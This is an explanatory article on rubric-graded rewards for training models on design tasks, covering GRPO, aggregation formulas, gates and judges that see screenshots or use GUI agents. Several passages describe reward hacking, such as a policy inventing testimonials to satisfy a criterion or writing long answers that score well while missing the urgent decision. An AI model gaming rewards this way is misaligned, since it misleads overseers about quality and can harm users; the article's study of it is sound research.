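# Rubric-graded rewards for tasks with no ground truth, such as interface design

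## What can a reward measure when a design has no right answer?

Rubric-graded rewards are a method for training AI models on work with no correct answer to check against, such as web pages, posters and slides. The model being trained, called the policy, makes several attempts at a request. A second AI model, the judge, grades each attempt against a written list of criteria, the rubric. A rule combines the grades into one number, the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward stands in for the opinions of the designers or users who would otherwise have to look at every attempt.

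Suppose the request is a landing page for a children's dental clinic. The first attempt has pale grey text on white, a booking button below four paragraphs of clinic history, and content that runs off the right edge of a phone screen. The second opens with a cartoon hippo, bright colours and a large booking button. The third has the same button beside quiet photographs of the treatment room, for parents of nervous children who want to see it before they visit. A grader can easily tell that the first page is the worst without a model answer, but there is no single correct page that the other two should have matched.

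In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) also observe that design quality has no single correct answer, yet experienced designers agree on many failures. These include weak hierarchy (nothing shows the eye where to look first), cramped spacing, low contrast and inconsistent components. A program can measure some of these on the finished page. It can check whether text contrast meets a published accessibility threshold, whether spacing follows a consistent scale, and whether the page fits a narrow screen. So part of a design has something close to a right answer, and the rest is harder to grade.

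### Two meanings of "no ground truth"

Researchers say that tasks such as interface design lack a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to compare against. This can mean that many different answers are good, or that competent people disagree about which answer is best.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) use virtual try-on as an example of a task with many good answers. A model generates a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. The fabric may drape in several ways and the light may vary, but a sleeve of the wrong length is always an error. They argue that in such tasks the possible errors form a smaller and more orderly set than the possible successes, so a judge does better to count errors than to look for the features of an ideal image. A checklist drawn from one ideal answer would penalise others that are just as good, while one loose enough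 to accept them all would hardly separate good from bad.

The argument applies only partly to the clinic page, because it assumes that an output without visible errors is a good one. A page can be free of errors and still be dull. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked professional designers to explain their choices between app screens. When both screens were readable, the designers often chose the one that looked more modern and polished, a difference that counting errors does not measure.

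The same study measured how much competent designers disagree. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional interface work, compared the same 600 pairs of mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was highest on forms, at 72%, and fell to 54–57% on login flows, camera screens and media players. Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on the 106 most contested pairs, and their disagreements came from different preferences, not mistakes. Some preferred a short, calm list of options, while others wanted more on the screen. They also split over light and dark themes, large decorative images, and whether one button should dominate or many features should show at once.

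Disagreement on this scale could mean that there is no shared preference for a reward to measure. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility on posters, logos, social media graphics and similar work from image generators. Two panels of five designers ranked four designs per prompt on nine criteria. The researchers then compared the votes with three patterns: random choice, rival camps with opposed tastes, and a weak common order blurred by individual differences. One test counted cycles, in which a panel's majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle in about 21% of prompts, and the researchers reasoned that rival camps would produce more. The results favour a weak common order. The actual rates ran from 6% to 15%, and although only four of the nine criteria were significantly below the random rate on their own, none was above it.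 The panels' rankings also agreed more than chance would predict on every criterion.

Some of the disagreement among designers is individual taste, which is stable enough for a model to learn. Peng and colleagues found that a model tuned on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model tuned on the pooled choices of all twenty, even though the pooled data set was twenty times as large. A single reward can therefore capture the preferences that designers share, but where they differ, whoever builds it has to decide whose taste counts.

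### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a policy produces an output, a reward function scores it, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. This doesn't require an example of a correct output. The policy learns only from the score, so nothing in training pushes it toward qualities the score doesn't measure.

Most work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a further network, about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and lets the policy's own attempts set the expectation. It samples a group of attempts at the same request, scores them all, and gives each attempt an advantage:

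advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used a group of 64 answers for each question, and Choubey and colleagues used a group of eight web pages for each task.

Suppose four attempts at the clinic page score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A judge that scored every page 0.1 higher would produce the same advantages, so uniform harshness or generosity does no harm. But small random differences can produce large advantages. If three pages score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the top page gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the best page got in the first group, where the differences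 were real. A judge for GRPO must therefore order similar pages correctly, even if its absolute scores are off.

A policy can also raise its reward without improving the quality the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. With a rubric, this means satisfying the criteria superficially. For example, if a criterion requires evidence that parents trust the clinic, three invented testimonials may earn the point.

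### Where the reward comes from

The first widely used way to reward tasks without a scoring formula was to ask people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip. The policy was then trained on these scores. People only had to recognise good behaviour, not define or demonstrate it. About an hour of their time was enough to teach the simulated robot a backflip, for which no one had a convincing formula.

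In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, and people preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The researchers noted that the training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves, and not with human values at large. A reward built from designers' choices has the same limit. Preference data is also expensive, and it records which output won but not why, so the reward model has to infer the reason and often infers a wrong one, such as length or formatting.

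Mathematics and programming tasks can be graded without relying on human opinion. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the name Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for a method that replaces the reward model with a mechanical check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the approach famous. For mathematics, the policy had to put its answer in a box that a program could read, and for programming, its code had to pass prepared tests. During training, accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them. For general requests, which had no mechanical check, it used a preference-based reward, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

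A mechanical check can test whether the clinic page loads and its text is legible, but not whether the hippo suits the clinic. A reward for suitability has to come from a reward model trained on human preferences, an AI judge's overall score, or a judge's verdicts on the criteria in a rubric.

An overall score is the simplest reward to set up, and it needs no human labels. The judge, usually a large general-purpose model that can read both images and text, is given the request and the result and returns a score, for instance from 1 to 10. But this score combines everything about the design, so a researcher can't tell whether a 6 is due to the colours or a missing address, and the training procedure doesn't get that information either.

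A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. For the clinic, these might be whether the booking button is visible on a phone without scrolling, whether the page gives the address and opening hours, and whether the illustrations share one style. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe the basic form of the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores. They consider this more legible and controllable than a single opaque number, because a developer can see why an output scored low and change what training rewards. However, a person or a model has to write the criteria, and anything the list omits goes unrewarded.

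Written criteria have guided AI feedback since 2022, when Constitutional AI applied a fixed set of principles to every request. Their use as a direct reward for individual tasks spread after Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with a separate rubric for each. They describe rubrics as a middle ground between mechanical checks and preference rankings, and note that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, date the use of rubrics as a reward signal to 2025 and 2026. Before that, rubrics served mainly to evaluate finished models and guide their alignment.

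Rewards for web pages now tend to combine these measures. In *WebCoder* (2026), a page that fails to build or render receives no reward. A page that builds and renders receives a weighted sum of programmatic checks and an AI judge's score, with the judge's score weighted at 0.4. Choubey and colleagues also compare the attempts in a group with one another, arguing that some qualities show only when two pages are seen side by side.

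Even a well-built mixture may measure something other than appeal. *GDB-Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to write prompts for an image generator, with metrics of design quality as its reward. The resulting graphics followed their specifications more closely, for example in colour, but were not consistently more attractive.

### Three standards, and how to measure agreement

Checking whether a reward tracks quality requires a standard from outside the training loop, and there are three candidates. The first is the judgment of expert designers, who can compare pages without knowing which model made them. Choubey and colleagues use a panel of three to five senior designers this way. They never include the panel's choices in the reward, but they use them to select which automatic signals to include. The second is what end users say they prefer, which the clinic could learn by asking parents.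 The third is what users do. The simplest way for the clinic to measure this is an A/B test, which sends visitors to one of two versions at random and compares how many book an appointment. These three standards can disagree. Parents might say they like the hippo and still book more often through the plainer page, while a designer rejects both for their typography.

One way to measure agreement with people is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read but can easily mislead, because raters also agree by chance. If two raters each pass 90% of pages at random, they will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

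Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In *DesignPref*, two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs. With two options chosen about equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.624 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.248, about a quarter of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1).

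Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but is calculated from disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count small disagreements less than large ones. For the designers' two-way choices, alpha is also 0.248. The designers also rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". An alpha for such ratings is hard to interpret unless the type of scale is given, because the same ratings can produce different values. Alpha is 0.104 when the ratings are treated as four unrelated labels. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports 0.265 when they are treated as an ordered scale. Its other agreement figures match those of *DesignPref* to the third decimal place, so both papers probably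 describe the same ratings.

Choubey and colleagues calculate that estimating an agreement rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 385 pairs.

The human ceiling is the rate at which people agree with one another, and no judge should be expected to agree with people more often than that. Its value depends heavily on how it is calculated. Zhu and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.741, the average rate at which a designer sides with the majority of a five-person panel. Their panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%, and weighting those shares by 1, 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.741. This method raises the figure because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69. The same splits imply that two designers from a panel agree with each other on only about 58% of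 pairs. A judge that agreed with individual designers 58% of the time would therefore do as well as another designer, but would seem to fall well short if compared with 0.741.

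## How does a rubric become a reward?

Gunjal and colleagues developed a procedure for turning a rubric into a reward, and later papers often use this procedure as their baseline. Their questions came from medicine and science, but the calculation is the same for a web page.

### Writing and weighting the criteria

A language model wrote a separate rubric for each training question, using the question and a reference answer. The prompt specified 7 to 20 criteria, each classed as essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). The finished rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

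One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Two essential criteria require the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. An important criterion is met if the answer explains why doctors correct only part of the bicarbonate deficit at first. A pitfall criterion applies to answers that ignore the danger of correcting the deficit too fast.

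The instructions also required each criterion to be self-contained, so that a judge could apply it without specialist knowledge. The dosing criterion states the dose, so a judge that couldn't calculate it can still check whether the answer gives it. Some design criteria are also self-contained, such as whether the dental clinic's page shows its opening hours. A criterion like "the page reassures nervous parents" is not, because the judge needs expertise to decide whether the page meets it.

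The rubric-writing model generated a numerical weight for each criterion, but the researchers replaced these with one hand-chosen value per class: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall.

### From verdicts to one number

Gunjal and colleagues compared two aggregations. In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately, and a formula combines the answers:

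reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the attempt meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the class labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to the range 0 to 1. The judge determines how much each criterion counts, with no fixed formula.

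With explicit aggregation, a rubric for the clinic page from the earlier example might have four criteria: the booking button is visible on a phone without scrolling (weight 4), the page gives the address and opening hours (3), the illustrations share one style (2), and the headline mentions children (1). The policy makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Button (4) | Address and hours (3) | One style (2) | Headline (1) | Reward | Advantage |
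|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | no | no | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.212. A's reward is 0.3 above the average, so its advantage is 0.3 ÷ 0.212, or 1.41. B has a prominent button but no address, while C has the address but hides the button. Both get the average reward, so both have an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from this group about whether B or C is better.

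Training uses only the total of the judge's separate verdicts, and the advantage also applies to the whole page. Training therefore makes A's weak headline more likely along with the rest of the page, and makes D's correct address less likely. Over many groups, these errors should roughly cancel, since pages with an address will tend to outscore pages without one.

### What the experiments found

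Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 questions in each field. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the main baseline, the same judge had no rubric and gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 10, called a Likert score. The tests were HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

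Implicit aggregation did best overall, beating the Likert baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain for a model that scores 24% is about seven percentage points. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because it has an answer key.

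Part of the benefit came from the reference answers rather than the rubric format. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench questions, a model trained on an overall rating scored 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference raised the score to 31.7%, and using rubrics written from the reference raised it to 35.9%. The reference alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points gained.

The exact weights mattered little. In a further test, the score was 37.2% with all criteria and labels, and 38.8% without the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria contributed something.

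The researchers describe explicit weights as easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies another problem, which arises when the judge returns a graded score instead of yes or no. Suppose pages score 0.95 if they meet one criterion and 0.05 if they miss it, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another criterion. With equal weights, the first criterion moves the reward 4.5 times as much as the second, even though the judge separates good pages from bad correctly on both.

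*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally against implicit aggregation, because a single overall verdict dilutes each criterion. If ten criteria count equally, a difference on one of them shifts the overall comparison by only a tenth of its size, and the information about that criterion falls to roughly a hundredth. The policy also gets no signal about which criterion decided the verdict. Checking criteria separately solves these problems for the judge, but summing the verdicts still gives the policy only one number, as with pages B and C.

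### When minor points offset a serious failure

Page C is meant to take bookings, yet it earned 0.6 with its booking button out of sight. A weighted sum allows this because points from any criterion can make up for points lost on any other.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect in medicine. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on a weighted sum, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about urgent care, and is much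 easier to produce.

They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only the aggregation. Asking the judge to score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost points. Grouping related criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, recovered a third. This supports implicit aggregation and shows that good criteria can still make a bad reward. The damage did not extend to writing tasks, where two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's work to the untrained model's in nearly every comparison. Interface design resembles writing in matters of style, but a functional failure, such as a booking form that doesn't work, is more like a missed diagnosis.

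A rubric can also subtract points for a fault. *RAR^2* (2026) gives a formula in which negative weights count in the numerator but not in the denominator. Suppose the clinic's rubric has a fifth criterion, "the page contains invented testimonials", with a weight of −2. If page A contains some, its reward falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrased their pitfalls positively, which here would be "the page avoids invented testimonials", so a page gains points for avoiding the fault.

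With GRPO, penalizing a fault and rewarding its absence are equivalent if the judge is equally accurate on both. Rewarding the absence adds a constant to every reward in the group and rescales the results, and neither change affects the advantages. The exception is a formula that raises all negative totals to zero, which makes the worst pages tie. The judge may also be more accurate with one wording than the other.

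In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model scored lower when its training rubrics included penalties. They built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the medical ones, with and without negatively weighted criteria. The model scored 66.2 on HealthBench with positive criteria only and 63.2 with penalties added. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the scores were 75.3 and 74.2. They attribute the result to judges' low accuracy on negative criteria, which earlier work on HealthBench had reported. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. They suspect that a model writing a rubric in advance is poor at predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

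Neither a penalty nor a lost bonus stops a policy from earning the points back elsewhere. A gate does. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdict on each of a set of special constraints:

final reward = ordinary reward × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each s is 1 if the attempt respects the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation makes the whole reward zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, treats a confirmed pitfall the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is slightly more lenient, setting the reward to zero if an attempt scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them.

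Making the booking button a gate in the clinic example leaves A's and B's rewards at 0.9 and 0.6 but reduces C's and D's to zero. The advantages become 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. B now ranks above C, as the clinic would want, but C ties with D even though C meets three criteria and D meets only one. If all four pages had hidden the button, all four rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. A gate therefore suits requirements that the policy already meets some of the time and that the judge can check reliably, because one wrong verdict can reduce the whole reward to zero.

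### One rubric for all prompts, or one for each

Writing a new rubric for every request takes more work than reusing one, and the evidence is mixed on whether the extra work is worthwhile. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed rubric that graded every answer on whether it was correct, complete, concise and helpful. It did worse than question-specific rubrics, which they say is because it didn't capture what each question required.

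In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a slight difference in the other direction when they trained a model to write video screenplays. The average score was 72.8 out of 100 with six criteria shared by all scripts of one type, such as 2D animation, and 72.0 with a separate rubric for each request. The shared criteria summarized the request-specific ones, so they described what makes a good script of that type and were far more specific than "correct and concise". How well the criteria fit the task probably matters more than whether every prompt has its own list. A page rubric can reasonably combine both kinds, with shared criteria for legibility and layout and specific ones for the clinic's opening hours.

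### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious people to write rubrics, but they are expensive. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, training with physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8% on HealthBench. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers led to 35.9%, while those it wrote without reference answers led to only 32.0%. Expert knowledge helped, but it could come from the reference answers instead of expert-written rubrics. Interface design has no reference answers, though a good designer's page could serve as one, with the drawbacks of any checklist based on a single ideal.

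Li and colleagues improved model-written rubrics in three stages. First, a model writes criteria using a sample answer and a set of principles for good rubrics, such as testing one thing per criterion. The second stage merges lists written this way by several different models, so that one model's blind spots matter less. Finally, a model compares two excellent answers and adds criteria that separate the exceptional from the merely good. The HealthBench score rose from 60.9 with simple generation to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2 as the researchers added each stage. In another comparison, replacing only the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1.

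*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that developers pay for writing the rubrics only once, but for judging at every training step. They can therefore afford a slow, expensive process for writing them. A strong model can write the criteria and a cheaper one can apply them.

Another approach is to derive the rubric from preferences. A designer may choose one page over another without being able to state a rule, and a model can propose one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a request with a preferred and a rejected response and asked it for criteria that would explain the choice. One request was to put the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred response was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you". The model produced a hard rule, that the response must be in the negative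 form, and two broader principles, that it should keep the original intent and structure.

To filter out unreliable rubrics, the researchers had the same model judge the pair again with the rubric, and kept the rubric only if the model picked the preferred response. This is a weak test for a single pair, since a useless rubric would pass half the time if the model guessed. The researchers used the remaining rubrics to train one 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria from the request alone and another to choose between responses. Together the two averaged 70.1 on a set of tests of preference prediction, compared with 57.7 when the original model did both jobs without this training. For the science and medical questions, the preferences came from existing reward models rather than people, so the rubrics may reflect those models' biases.

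*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, a system that trains both the rubric writer and the judge by reinforcement learning. No one can say what the correct rubric is, so the writer earns a reward of 1 if the judge, using the writer's rubric, picks the response that the data marks as preferred, and 0 otherwise. Training alternates between the judge, which learns first while the rubrics stay fixed, and the writer, which learns while the judge stays fixed. Reversing the order lowered the average test score from 74.8 to 72.4, apparently because an untrained judge gives the writer a noisy signal.

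The Rubric-ARM judge compares two responses, so scoring a single response requires a baseline. The policy writes the baseline, and the judge compares each new attempt with it twice, once in each order. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one, and 0 if it loses both. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its average on instruction-following and preference tests from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 using another trained judge, RM-R1. A related method, which used the judge's choices as preference data, raised the model's score only slightly on creative writing, the test closest to design, from 37.4 to 39.3. Gunjal and colleagues' method reached 38.8.

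A rubric writer trained on preferences can infer the wrong reason for a choice, just as a reward model can. For example, it can attribute a choice to large photographs when people liked the uncluttered layout that came with them.

### Rubrics that change during training

A criterion stops being useful once every attempt meets it. If all four clinic pages show the address, the criterion adds 0.3 to every reward, and GRPO removes that 0.3 when it subtracts the group's average reward. As the policy improves, this happens to more of the criteria.

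Tian and colleagues' method replaces those criteria during training. For each request, the policy writes eight scripts and the judge scores them on three to eight criteria. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement if all eight scripts get full marks on it. Criteria on which every script scores badly stay, since they may describe something the policy still has to learn. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, compares the eight scripts for differences in quality that the remaining criteria miss, and writes up to three replacements worth the same number of points. The judge rescores the same scripts on the new criteria before the policy updates.

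In one case, all eight scripts included everything requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script's ending did, and it kept full marks. Another scored zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

The researchers compared replacements that rewarded a desirable quality, replacements that gave full marks when a script avoided a flaw seen in the current scripts, and updates that mixed the two. GPT-5.4 then scored scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures.

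| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacements that reward qualities | 74.0 |
| Mixed replacements | 74.6 |
| Replacements that target flaws | 75.8 |

The success of flaw criteria doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result on penalties, because these criteria awarded points for avoiding a flaw and carried no negative weights. They also described faults that actually appeared in the policy's work, which someone writing a rubric before training can only guess at. This fits Ikezogwo and colleagues' argument that errors are easier to list than successes, although someone has to look at the current work to find the errors.

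GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and scored the results, so independent checks matter. Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured the flaw-targeting version when it compared scripts without labels showing which method had produced them. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs, with three ratings per pair. Most raters preferred the flaw-targeting version in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13, and the other nine pairs were tied or unresolved. Counting those nine as half a win each gives the flaw-targeting version a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. The students were not screenwriters, so their ratings are evidence of readers' preferences, not of professional quality.

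Changing the rubric during training did not by itself produce a gain. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that revise criteria during training, and both scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics. Their own method replaces only criteria that have stopped distinguishing between scripts. It needed about 8% more calls to the judge and rubric writer than training with fixed rubrics. At the end of training, new scripts still earned 96% of the points available on the replaced criteria, so the policy had mostly kept what it had learned.

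In Guan, Hu and colleagues' *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy writes the new criteria itself. Because it could earn reward by writing easy ones, its reward for rubric writing depends on whether the criteria separate its current responses and whether several independently sampled rubrics rank those responses similarly. A frozen copy of the original model rejects invalid criteria, and a base rubric applies throughout. With an 8-billion-parameter model, *EvoRubric* averaged 56.3 across medical, scientific and writing tests, compared with 52.9 for fixed rubrics. On creative writing, the scores were 45.9 and 41.8. The final judge came from a different model family than the training judge, so the policy is less likely to have merely learned one judge's preferences.

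## What does the judge see of a page, image or slide?

A judge can apply a criterion only to the evidence it receives. From the clinic page's source code, it can confirm that a booking button exists but not that a parent would notice it. A screenshot shows the button's size and position but not whether clicking it opens the booking form. Systems that train on web pages therefore run each page before judging it, and some also interact with it.

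### From code to reward

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system called VisRL. Suppose its policy writes the clinic page as one file of code using React, a common library for building interfaces. A quick filter first discards files that almost certainly won't work, such as those that break off before the end. If the file passes, a program creates a fresh project, installs the libraries the page needs, builds the page and opens it in a browser. It allows up to five minutes for the installation and six for the build.

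A judge grades a screenshot from 0 to 5. The rubric gives up to two points for visual design, up to two for the range of components shown, such as forms, charts and tabs, and up to one for overall polish. It deducts 0.3 for misaligned elements and 0.3 for broken images. A blank page or a visible error message scores zero.

Next, a GUI agent (an AI model that clicks, types and scrolls) tests the page. A script numbers the input boxes, buttons and links on a screenshot. A vision model looks at the numbered screenshot and proposes actions, such as typing a name into box 0 and clicking button 2, and the script carries them out. An action succeeds if the expected text appears or the page changes, and fails if an error appears or nothing happens. The agent's score is the share of actions that succeed.

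The last step combines the scores:

reward = 0.6 × screenshot score + 0.3 × agent score + 0.1 × code score + penalties

The code score rises with signs of a fuller implementation, such as code that responds to clicks. If the clinic page gets 4 out of 5 for its screenshot (0.8 after rescaling), passes three of four actions and has a code score of 0.5, its reward is 0.48 + 0.225 + 0.05, or 0.755. If the failed action was clicking the booking button, the fault that matters most to the clinic lowers the reward by only 0.075.

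Running every page makes training slow. Each VisRL training step took 15 to 30 minutes on four H100 GPUs, so 100 steps took one to two days.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Syntax errors, missing files, whether a feature is present | How the page looks, whether the feature works | Reading text, with no browser |
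| First screenshot | What a visitor sees before scrolling | Content further down, other screen sizes, behaviour | A build, a browser and one image to judge |
| Full-page screenshot | All visible content and the overall layout | Where the first screen ends, closed menus, behaviour | The same, with a larger image |
| Before-and-after pair | Whether one action visibly changed the page | Controls that nobody tried, effects that aren't visible | Model calls for every action |
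| Interaction record | Which actions worked, what text changed, which errors appeared | Whether the page is attractive | Many model calls and the waiting time between them |

Source code is the easiest evidence to give a judge, but it is a poor guide to appearance. In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a judge that read only the HTML, then trained them again with a reward that added screenshots, a syntax check and a GUI agent. On a 100-point scale of visual quality, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.1 before reinforcement learning, 79.0 with the code-only reward and 81.9 with the full one. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.5, 78.2 and 81.2. The code-only reward barely changed either score. The full reward raised both, though the syntax check and GUI agent may account for part of the gain.

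A full-page screenshot shows more than a picture of the first screen, but it presents the page as one tall image and doesn't mark where the visitor's screen ends. A judge with only that image can't apply the clinic's criterion that the booking button be visible without scrolling.

Another gap is how a page looks at different screen sizes. Tsai and colleagues test finished pages in a browser 1280 by 800 pixels, about the shape of a laptop screen. In one prompt for comparing two pages, Xiao and colleagues ask the judge to estimate, from visual cues in one image, how well each design would adapt to phones and tablets. The direct method is to capture the page at phone, tablet and desktop widths and show the judge all three images. This requires more images per judgement but no new build, and it would reveal that the clinic page's text runs off the edge of a phone screen.

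Screenshots of any size don't show how a page behaves when someone uses it. Tsai and colleagues found that training on the screenshot score alone produced attractive pages that often didn't work. Training on the agent's score alone produced working pages that looked plain. VisRL's scoring method probably contributes to the plainness, because the agent tests only the controls it finds. A page with one working button can earn full marks, while a page with six controls has more that could fail.

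The benefit of adding the agent was smaller on *WebUIProof*'s own benchmark, where another GUI agent runs about 3,000 prepared tests on 219 tasks. On general web pages, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 26.1% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example pages), 38.8% after further training with a screenshot judge, and 41.8% with the full VisRL reward. Build failures fell from 56.3% to 41.4% and then 36.1%. Dividing each score by the share of pages that built gives about 60%, 66% and 65%, so the full reward beat the screenshot judge only because more pages built. On 3D simulations, where every page built, the full reward added less than one point.

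### AesCoder: a screenshot judge and a GUI agent

Most of the reported gains for systems like these are on benchmarks that AI models score, sometimes the same models that supplied the reward. AesCoder, by Xiao and colleagues, is an example.

AesCoder first checks a page's syntax with HTMLHint, a rule-based checker. Testing only whether the page runs would be too easy, because browsers display even badly broken HTML. A page gets 1 if it passes and −1 if it fails, and a failing page skips the remaining checks.

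For pages that pass, GPT-5 examines a full-page screenshot and the request. It awards up to 40 points for following the instructions, 30 for aesthetics and readability, and 30 for structure and cohesion. The prompt includes instructions to use the full range of scores and to reserve 90 or above for nearly perfect work. GPT-5 also explains its scores, but training uses only the total.

A GUI agent running on GPT-4o lists the ways a visitor might use the page, ranks them by importance and tries the top three. It compares screenshots from before and after each action, and awards a point only if the page responds correctly. Typing into a search box earns no point unless the search button then works, and opening a list earns none if clicking its items does nothing. The score is the number of successes rather than the proportion, so a page with one working button can earn only one of the three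 points.

The combined reward is:

reward = 0.1 × syntax + 0.8 × screenshot + 0.1 × interaction

How much interaction matters depends on how the screenshot and interaction scores are scaled. If both run from 0 to 1, three working controls count for as much as 12.5 points on GPT-5's 100-point scale. If the formula used the raw scores, with screenshots out of 100 and interaction out of 3, the three controls would count for less than half a point. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent sometimes fails at a task the page supports, so the page loses the point. They limited the agent to three interactions because GUI agents still had low success rates.

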